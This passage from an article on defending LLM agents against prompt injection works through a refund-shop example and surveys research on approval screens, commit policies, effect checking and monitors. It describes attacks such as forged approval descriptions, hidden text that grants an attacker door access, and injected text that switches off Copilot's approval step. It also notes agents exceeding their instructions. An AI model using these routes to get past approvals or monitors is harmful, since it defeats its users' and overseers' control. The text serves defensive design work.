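Cordon's overhead is harder to judge. The risky workflows took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when the approver accepted every request. They took 23.6 seconds when the approver rejected risky requests, because the runs ended sooner. Excluding the approval wait, the workflows ran about a quarter faster with Cordon, but they were designed to go wrong, so ordinary tasks may not see the same saving. Cordon's control code accounted for 22–23% of the running time excluding approval waits, which is probably a better guide to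 its overhead. On ordinary tasks from two existing benchmarks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

### Tentative beliefs

An agent can also act on information before anyone has checked it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in agents that share a memory. In its running example, a support agent looks up order 841 and stores the belief that the order qualifies for a refund. With an ordinary memory, another agent could pay the refund a moment later, even if the lookup had returned outdated data.

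MemTX marks each new belief as tentative. Before committing it, code makes four checks:

- The agent that wrote the belief is confident enough, or the source has enough authority.
- The belief is valid at the current time.
- It doesn't conflict with a newer or more authoritative belief.
- It doesn't depend on anything that the system is withdrawing.

While a new belief is tentative, MemTX blocks irreversible calls, such as the refund, but allows reversible ones. Cordon lets the agent prepare the refund but holds it in the outbox until the task passes validation.

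The developers tested MemTX on 90 cases of their own, 60 with a trap and 30 without. MemTX was the only one of nine methods that caused no harm with any of five models, although its overall score on the strongest model was statistically tied with the best alternative.

A check of 5.5 million states of the protocol found no violation of its rules, but even the strictest rule requires only that the memory contain at least one fully vetted belief. The refund does not have to depend on that belief. The tests with language models used a weaker rule.

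### A lifecycle for irreversible calls

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a simpler procedure that handles one irreversible call at a time. It is meant for agents that load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that may come from strangers. Each call goes through four states:

1. Request: the agent proposes the call, and the software logs it.
2. Decide: a component called the broker approves or denies the call. The broker can apply written rules, consult a remote service or ask a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the default is denial.
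3. Execute: if the broker approved, the software performs the action and logs whether it succeeded.
4. Audit: a shared identifier links the records of the request, the decision and the result.

Metere's criterion for correctness is that external side effects match the approved and executed calls in the log one to one. If the shop's mail server has sent an email with no matching log entry, the agent has bypassed the broker, and if an entry has no matching email, the log is wrong. Metere only sketches an evaluation of this criterion, so the case for it is mainly a design argument.

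For the shop, the commit policy would be the broker and ask a person only when a rule requires it. Metere argues that people who have to approve every irreversible call end up approving without reading. He proposes verifying skills in advance, so that a person decides only on calls the verification doesn't cover.

### What the approver has to see

One kind of release check is a human approver, whose judgment depends heavily on what the screen shows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. Technical users can often judge such a command, but other people usually can't.

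Even a readable prompt can leave out the context that makes an action harmful. Suppose a user has told an agent that nobody outside the company may see the salary figures. The agent copies the figures into a report and later asks for permission to email `report.pdf` to a supplier. The request looks harmless to someone who has forgotten what the report contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives four principles for such prompts, which here would mean the following:

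- Quote the user's restriction word for word.
- Show the exact file and recipient, as the monitoring software recorded them.
- State the combined consequence, namely that the supplier will receive the salary figures.
- Link that statement to the earlier steps that support it, and show where evidence is missing.

Course slides from UT Austin recommend that approval prompts also show an action's timing and preconditions. In their example, an agent asks to publish a make-up quiz for one student. The approver sees when the quiz opens and closes, and that it can be published only if no one has attempted it yet. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether the user could recover from the action. The reversibility classes described earlier could supply this information.

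When the action is a command, the software can run it before approval and report the effects. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the approver is a language model that receives the command and a report of its observed effects. If the model approves, the software keeps the resulting state. The model has to be told not to follow instructions in the files and outputs it reads, and it might follow them anyway. A person could use the same report to decide whether to approve.

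### Approving exactly what runs

Many coding agents themselves write the description that the user approves. In 2025, the security company Checkmarx showed that an attacker who controls the agent can forge this description, in an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) gives an example in which the user sees "Apply the recommended editor settings" while the command downloads and runs an attacker's code.

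Weng calls the missing property consent integrity and sets four conditions for it:

- Trusted software outside the agent describes the action, based on the action itself.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go.
- The agent can't change what the screen shows or answer the prompt itself.
- Only the action that the person approved can run.

Software can enforce the last condition with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data that in practice changes whenever the data does. If the person approved action *a*, the software runs action *b* only if

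hash(*b*) = hash(*a*).

Describing arbitrary commands is much harder. Weng built a prototype that lets commands through without a prompt if they use trusted tools and look harmless. It let through 10.0% of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs. It labelled 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool was not on the trusted list. A longer list would reduce these prompts but let more abuse through. The prototype doesn't enforce the condition about the screen, and Weng didn't test whether people understand the descriptions.

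A typed commit tool avoids most of this difficulty because each argument has a fixed meaning. Code can turn `refund(order="order_1", amount="full", reason="faulty")` into a sentence that states the item, the sum and the card, without having to infer what a command would do.

However, the same call can have a different effect later. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent. Suppose a clerk approves a full refund for an order of one €120 coffee machine. Before the refund runs, the customer adds a €300 grinder to the order. The call and its hash are unchanged, but `full` now means €420. The approval should therefore apply to the resolved values (€120 to a particular card), and the hash should cover them too.

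*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the whole call, including the resolved values, while the call awaits approval, and later resumes from the saved copy. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime. The shop's records can still change while the clerk is deciding. For example, another employee might refund the same order by hand, so the code has to apply the refund rules again at release.

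### Approved actions with unapproved results

An action can run exactly as approved and still change something that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The call succeeds, but a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically when a record changes) also inserts a notification that was not part of the approval.

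Their system, EffectMatch, compares two collections of changes. *A* contains the changes that the application approved in advance, and *E* contains those that the action actually made. The comparison has three possible outcomes:

- Exact: the system has observed all the changes within its scope, and *E* = *A*.
- Diverged: it has observed all of them, and *E* ≠ *A*.
- Indeterminate: it can't establish that it has observed all of them.

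For the invoice, *E* contains the notification as well as the update, so the result is "diverged". EffectMatch holds the database transaction open for inspection, so it can cancel both changes. It also saves the decision so that later steps don't treat the invoice as paid. Each approval works only once and expires if the task's state changes, for example because someone blocks the vendor.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 206 public business tasks. EffectMatch allowed every correct execution and blocked every incorrect commit they tried. In a smaller test, they specified the approved outcomes for twelve tasks independently of the agent's calls. EffectMatch rejected all 39 combinations of task and fault in each of three repetitions. The researchers had anticipated these faults, and EffectMatch could observe the changes in the systems they tested.

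The method is weaker for actions outside the operator's own systems. If the agent sends a payment request and the response gets lost, EffectMatch can't cancel the payment. It can only record that the outcome is unknown and block automatic retries, since a retry might pay the invoice twice.

An exact match also doesn't mean that the approval was wise. If the clerk believes a false complaint and the shop pays exactly the approved refund, *E* still equals *A*.

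### Approval fatigue

People who face many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

Most permission prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic had a research company run a more informative, controlled test, which replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 coding sessions with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The paid testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Rejection rates may be higher in ordinary use, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less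 to lose. Anthropic published the results to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear.

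Experienced users may still supervise an agent when they approve its actions automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works well during a long programming task, but it can come too late to stop a payment.

Anthropic allows routine actions, such as reading files, under fixed rules and uses a classifier to decide whether to allow riskier ones. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so an injection in a web page can't reach it directly. In tests, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic doesn't recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

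The shop can keep the human approver but send them far fewer requests. Under the manager's rules, only refunds above €80 need approval. If each held refund reserves its amount from the daily limit of €1,000, no more than twelve can be waiting at once, because thirteen would total more than €1,040. Each request concerns a known order and has the same few fields, so the clerk doesn't have to interpret a command.

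The evidence that this makes people more careful is indirect. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to discuss than commands, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. The shop could test this better by occasionally including a request that the clerk should refuse.

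The manager also shouldn't raise the €80 limit just because the clerk approves every request. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a more formal version of typed approval to online payments. It lets a shopping agent prove to a merchant that its user authorised a purchase. Google developed AP2 and in April 2026 donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that works on secure login and payment standards. The current version is 0.2.

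AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment for them. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout that lists its contents.
2. The agent passes the details to a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary code. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to perform this role.
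3. The user reads the details and signs both mandates. Each contains the hash of the merchant's checkout.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for the payment.
5. The merchant checks that the hash in the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it created, and then takes the payment.

If an injection makes the agent change the basket after the user has signed, the hashes no longer match and the merchant rejects the purchase. In Weng's terms, the trusted surface protects what the user sees, and the hash ties the user's approval to the action that runs. All verification has to happen in deterministic code, even if a merchant also uses a language model.

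Version 0.2 also supports purchases when the user is absent. The user signs open mandates, which contain constraints such as "a kettle, at most €40" instead of a finished basket. The agent finds a kettle and signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment company then check them against the user's constraints. An open mandate works much like a commit policy that the user writes for one purchase. A hostile product page could still lead the agent to buy a worse kettle for €39.

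To prevent repeated purchases, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule depends on the agent's compliance, but AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A payment company that wants protection from a hijacked agent therefore also needs to track which mandates the agent has used.

Adoption is at an early stage. Lumar's *AP2*, a page from a website-testing company, described it as "early pilots" in July. The August version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, supports the mandates as an optional extension, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the FIDO Alliance will develop specifications from AP2 and a related Mastercard framework.

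### A €200 refund

AP2 covers purchases, not refunds, but the shop can handle refunds with the same combination of typed fields, a trusted screen and a one-time approval. Suppose a customer writes that a €200 espresso machine leaks, and the shop has already refunded €310 that day.

1. The model proposes `refund(order="order_1", amount="full", reason="faulty")`, followed by a reply that confirms the refund.
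2. The policy code finds no earlier refund, and 310 + 200 = 510 is below the daily limit. Because €200 is above €80, the answer is `ask`.
3. The code saves the order number, the sum of €200.00 and the card, reserves the money, and puts the reply in an outbox.
4. A clerk sees these details on a screen that the agent can't write to: "Order 60417, one espresso machine. Refund €200.00 to the card ending 4417, which paid for the order." The customer's email appears separately, as a quotation from the customer. The model's own summary doesn't appear.
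5. If the clerk approves, the code checks that the saved details haven't changed and applies the refund rules again. It then marks the approval as used and sends the refund to the payment company with a unique identifier.
6. The code compares the company's response with the approved sum and card. If they match, it releases the reply.

If the clerk refuses, the code frees the reserved money, cancels the reply and passes the ticket to an employee. A clerk who isn't sure whether the machine leaks can ask the customer to return it first.

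If the payment company doesn't respond, the code marks the refund's status as unknown and looks up the refund by its identifier before trying again. The reply stays in the outbox until the company confirms the refund.

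## When the limit on harm holds

The typed tools, rules, allowlists and approvals described so far let the shop work out what its agent could cost it on the worst possible day, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. That calculation rests on four premises:

- Every effect passes through the commit point, where code checks it.
- Injected text can't change the policy that the code applies.
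- Each permitted call is tolerable by itself.
- Every permitted sequence of calls is tolerable.

Call a sequence of calls *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*n*</sub> permitted if the policy allows each call in the state that the earlier calls have left behind. If *H* measures harm, then

harm ≤ max { *H*(*c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*n*</sub>) : the sequence is permitted }.

This bound doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. The premise about sequences includes the one about single calls, since one call is a short sequence. But a developer can review a tool's calls one by one, while there are far too many sequences to review that way.

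### Effects that bypass the check

Saltzer and Schroeder named the relevant principle in 1975. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Zhou and Zhang point out in their November 2026 survey that agents make this harder, because a single action can have effects in other tools, other agents and outside services. They also stress that the place where a developer puts the check determines which operations it can see and which effects it can block:

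| Place of the check | What it sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Anything the tool does beyond its description |
| Web request | The address and content of each request | What the request is for, unless someone has mapped requests to actions |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Whether a connection to the payment company carries a refund of €20 or €900 |

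A shell tool call is especially hard to check because the shell runs whatever programs a line of text names, so one call can delete files and contact servers. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight coding agents in production use and found that all of them pass the approved text to a system shell. If the checking code parses that text differently from the shell, the shell performs a different action from the one the code approved.

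A list of forbidden commands doesn't solve this. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's built-in list for Claude Code missed a common program that can also run arbitrary code. *CARE* (2026) cites a separate, older flaw in how Claude Code validated commands.

In a browser, the tool call may be just `click(412, 280)`, and the page determines whether that click opens a menu or places an order. A check on web requests can distinguish the two if somebody has worked out which requests place orders, as the developers of one browser sandbox in the survey did.

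An agent's answer can have effects even when the agent makes no tool call. If the answer contains an image whose address includes private data, the reader's software may fetch the image automatically and so send the data to whoever runs the server. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system for checking tool calls. In a test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, FORGE cut the share of attacks that took effect from 14.1% to 0.2%. The remaining successes came through the agent's final text reply, which FORGE did not check in that test.

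A tool that seems only to read, or to write one file, may also send data out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described only as writing a file, but whose code also reports the file's size to a usage-tracking service. With the same line of code, the shop's lookup tool would disclose data as well as read it. Adam and colleagues propose analysing each tool's code to find all its effects before an agent may use it. They have tried this on one real tool server, so the evidence is preliminary.

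These examples show that a developer who checks only tool calls can't assume complete mediation. But the shop can come close, because its agent has no shell or browser, and its replies use fixed templates without links. The shop can also store the payment company's access key where only the refund tool's code can use it. Then, if a bug gave the agent another way onto the network, the agent couldn't use it to issue a refund.

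The limit also depends on what the key permits. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system then issues the agent a credential that permits it to send any mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly, but it can't enforce limits that the credential doesn't contain. If the payment company gave the shop a key that permitted only refunds to the original card, the company would enforce that limit even if the shop's own check failed.

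### Injected text and the policy

An agent that can write to its own policy can change its limits, as with an allowlist. *MOSAIC* (2026) cites a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot through which injected text could switch off the step where the user approves actions. The approval step itself worked, but the agent could write to the setting that controlled it. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any policy that permits actions that can alter the policy or the software that enforces it.

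Users can also weaken a policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SEAgent. When SEAgent asks the user about a risky action, the user can answer "always allow this pattern". This adds a permanent exception that overrides the existing rules, so a user who is fooled once has approved the same pattern for every later attack.

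An attacker may falsify the facts that the rules depend on without changing the rules themselves. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer can't contain an instruction, but a false "yes" would release a confidential document. Restricting the answer's format doesn't give the source authority to approve the release.

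The shop addresses these problems by keeping its rules in code that the agent has no tool to edit and taking its facts from payment records that only the shop's own software writes. If a model drafts extra rules for each email, the monotonic confinement described earlier keeps those drafts within the manager's limits. An attacker could still write to the manager and argue for a limit above €80. That would be ordinary fraud, and the manager would need the same caution as with any other unexpected request.

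### When one call is enough

Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a smart-home scenario. In CaMeL, a model writes the program before it sees any untrusted data. The owner asks the agent to give their daughter access to the front door and says her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL plans the right two calls, one to read the message and one to grant access. But hidden text in the message supplies the attacker's ID, so the attacker gets access to the house.

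CaMeL permits the call unless a rule restricts the ID's source. Limiting the number of calls wouldn't help because the attacker needs only one. Granting access to whoever a message names isn't tolerable by itself. The developer could restrict the tool to a list of family members or require the owner to confirm the name.

A call can be tolerable even when it is wrong. The shop's agent will sometimes refund a kettle that works, and the shop can accept this because an unapproved refund costs at most €80 and can only return money the customer has paid. If the shop couldn't accept that loss, it would have to lower the limit.

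The shop also has to reconsider its judgement when a tool changes. Zhou and Zhang note that a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. A review of the old version then does not cover the new disclosure.

### Harm from harmless calls

Calls that are safe separately can do harm together, even without an attacker. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, then to publish the whole project on GitHub. Both are ordinary requests, but the configuration file contains a private access key, so publishing the project exposes the key. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

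The shop's own tools have a similar flaw. Suppose cancelling a paid order automatically returns the customer's money. If the agent refunds an espresso machine and then cancels the order, the customer is paid back twice, because separate code handles each payment and only the refund code checks for earlier refunds. The shop can fix this by sending both payments through the same code and counting both towards the same limits.

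To prevent such harm in general, the code that checks a call has to take into account what came before it. The survey discusses three systems that do this.

#### Paths between tools

SEAgent records which agents, tools and databases have passed information to each other. People use a language model to help label each tool by what it does and how much they trust its output. Each rule then describes a path that information might take. For example, one rule denies any path that starts with unfiltered content from an external tool and ends with a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

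With suitable labels, no attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, while 39.1% succeeded against an undefended agent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how many AgentDojo tasks the protected agent could still complete. On a benchmark of everyday tool use, SEAgent did slightly better than an undefended agent on tasks with one tool or with at least three. On tasks with two tools, correctness fell from 79.3% to 71.3%, and in a second version of the test from 74.4% to 50.0%.

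SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, so it protects against a dangerous path only if someone has thought to write a rule for it. The rule above wouldn't suit the shop, because every refund starts with a stranger's email.

#### Rules over an event graph

FORGE keeps a graph of events, such as messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from recorded facts. One rule reads:

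`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule denies action *a* if it sends something outside, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Further rules pass these labels along the links between events, so an event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event, however many steps lie between them. This would also work when the sensitive file and the hostile text entered the session at different times.

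Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. The first copied the policy of FIDES, the Microsoft system described earlier. The second was more detailed and checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its arguments came from. An agent with neither set completed 83.7% of tasks, compared with 33.2% under the FIDES rules and 62.5% under the second set. Both sets let fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, so they differ mostly in how much legitimate work they block.

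FORGE hindered the agent less in simulated customer service, where the rules track each order's original payment method from one call to the next, which is close to what the shop needs. The share of successful tasks rose from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail and from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline. The gains were largest on tasks where FORGE had blocked a call. When FORGE blocks a call, it tells the agent why, so the agent can correct its mistake.

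#### The order of events

Some harm comes from a step the agent skips. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software for self-driving cars. One tool estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. The rules require a check of the estimate before anything uses it, but the agent skips the check. The final output may then be wrong, even though every call looks normal and the output passes its own test.

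VIGIL is a monitor that can enforce such rules. If *x* is a result that needs checking, the rule says that

for every step *j* that uses *x*, there is an earlier step *i* < *j* that checked *x*.

A language model translates written instructions into rules of this kind, and a solver applies them to the record of calls. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs. They gave the other methods in the comparison the same policies:

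| Method | Violations caught, out of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which checks one proposed action at a time | 34 | 12 |

The test favours VIGIL because many of these violations depend on the order of calls. On AgentDojo, where a violation can usually be detected from a single call, VIGIL did about as well as the language model.

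In one case VIGIL missed, the policy required an integrity check after the agent wrote an archive and before it deleted the original file. The agent ran a script that wrote the archive and immediately deleted the original, and VIGIL detected only one call. A rule about sequences therefore depends on complete mediation. In one false alarm, the instructions restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model left out the word "bulk" and VIGIL flagged a change to a single event.

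Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills, and 34 of its 44 alerts were real violations. In one, an agent kept resubmitting a job to expensive processors. Each submission was fine on its own, but the agent's instructions set no limit on retries, so the total cost had no limit either.

All three systems, and Cordon's check of a whole task before release, catch only the sequences that somebody has described. A budget is cruder, but it also covers sequences that nobody foresaw, provided the harm adds up the way money does.

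### The refund agent's worst day

Suppose an attacker has bought 30 items for €80 each. The attacker keeps them all and sends 30 emails, each with hidden text that takes full control of the model. Without a daily limit, the agent would refund

30 × €80 = €2,400.

The manager's rules limit the loss to €1,000. Twelve full refunds come to €960, and a half refund on another order uses up the remaining €40. The money goes back only to the cards used to pay for the orders.

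The limit applies to each day separately. A patient attacker could get the whole €2,400 in three days, with twelve refunds on each of the first two days and six on the third. But the attacker could never get more than that, because each order allows one refund of no more than its price. If the attacker has paid *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*n*</sub> for *n* orders, then over *k* days

loss ≤ min(1,000 × *k*, *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

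So the attacker can gain at most the goods. With the original `send_payment` tool, an attacker who had bought one kettle could have sent the shop's entire balance to any account. If the balance were €50,000, the daily limit would reduce the most the shop could lose in a day by 98%.

The €1,000 limit holds even if the clerk approves every refund above €80 without reading it, because the code counts those refunds too. Refunds that employees issue outside the agent's tools don't count towards the limit.

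The calculation also requires one shared record of the day's total. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and an agent that passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they buy two. Likewise, if the shop ran two copies of its agent with separate counters, it could lose €2,000 in a day.

Retries can cause the same problem. Payment services often recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but an agent that gets no answer may try something different, such as two half refunds instead of a full one. The shop avoids this by applying the limit to each order rather than each call.

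#### Harms outside the sum

A limit in euros leaves out several kinds of harm:

- Wrongly cancelled orders. An attacker can cancel only orders on their own account, provided the agent starts each ticket with fresh input. If it kept one long conversation, hidden text in one email could make it cancel other customers' orders as their tickets came up.
- Misleading replies. The agent could send an honest customer the wrong template, such as one that says their return arrived too late. The customer might then give up a refund they were owed.
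- Refused service. An attacker who uses up the €1,000 in the morning prevents the agent from refunding anyone else that day.

The budget itself causes the last of these. A lower limit reduces what an attacker can take but makes it easier for them to block everyone else. The shop could add a limit of €200 per customer per day, so that an attacker would need five accounts to exhaust the budget. It could also limit cancellations per hour, which would catch a faulty model as well as an attacker. Numerical limits can't ensure that the replies are true, so somebody should read a sample of them.

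### When actions are hard to list

The shop has only a few kinds of action, but a coding agent may need to run any command, install any package and write any program. It also reads documentation and code from strangers. Its harmful actions include writing insecure code, importing a malicious package and leaking data through a published change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs for such an agent.

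In one design, the user must confirm sensitive actions, but an attacker can avoid triggering the confirmation request. The injected text might make the agent write code that refers to a malicious package without installing it. When the program fails to run, the developer installs the missing package. The attack then succeeds, and a check on the agent's installations doesn't detect it because the agent didn't install the package.

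Another design restricts the agent to trusted documentation and code. This makes the agent much less useful, and the protection depends on which sources and tools the developer chooses.

The safest of the three uses a quarantined model to turn untrusted documentation into a strict description of the available functions. The coding agent never reads the original text, so it loses the explanations and examples, which programmers often rely on to use an unfamiliar library correctly.

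A program is hard to limit because it is free text that takes effect later, when somebody runs it. Even if code checks everything the agent does today, it may not check what the program does next week. For an agent that writes programs, the limit can cover where the program goes but not what it contains.

Current practice partly reflects this. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The agent could edit files but couldn't upload its changes to a shared repository until scanning tools had checked every recent edit for security flaws and exposed secrets. These checks might have caught the copied access key in the GitHub example, if the scanner recognised it as a key, but they wouldn't catch every subtle flaw that an attacker persuaded the agent to write.

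*AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a lower-level defence for coding agents that controls system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. A check at this level can cover a script's file and network access however the command was worded, but it can't easily distinguish a good change to a file from a bad one.

Listing safe commands in advance also causes false alarms. In the VIGIL test, all 47 of Progent's false alarms were harmless calls missing from its allowlist. The written policies rarely named every safe command, path or argument, and it is doubtful that anyone could name them all for coding work.

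### The case for general tools

A coding agent would lose most of its value without a shell. The agent can use a shell to combine existing programs in ways no developer planned for, and to work out what went wrong when a command fails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

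People may not accept the loss, though. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox without network access, as soon as these get in the way. A looser limit that users keep may therefore be safer in practice than a strict one that they disable.

General tools can even reduce what an agent discloses. Zhou and Zhang compare preparing a report from private records locally with sending the records to an outside analysis service. If the developer has removed the tool for running code, the agent may only be able to use the outside service, and the records then leave the organisation.

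These are good reasons to keep general tools for work inside a disposable sandbox that contains no secrets, but much weaker reasons to let the same tools send payments or publish code. A coding agent could use general tools freely inside the sandbox and still need a typed tool to publish its work to a named repository, with a review before release.

The shop gives up less, because most of its emails need a refund, a cancellation or a standard answer. Its agent can't split a refund between two cards or offer a voucher, so an employee has to handle those requests. If many customers ask for vouchers, the shop can build a voucher tool with its own types and budget.
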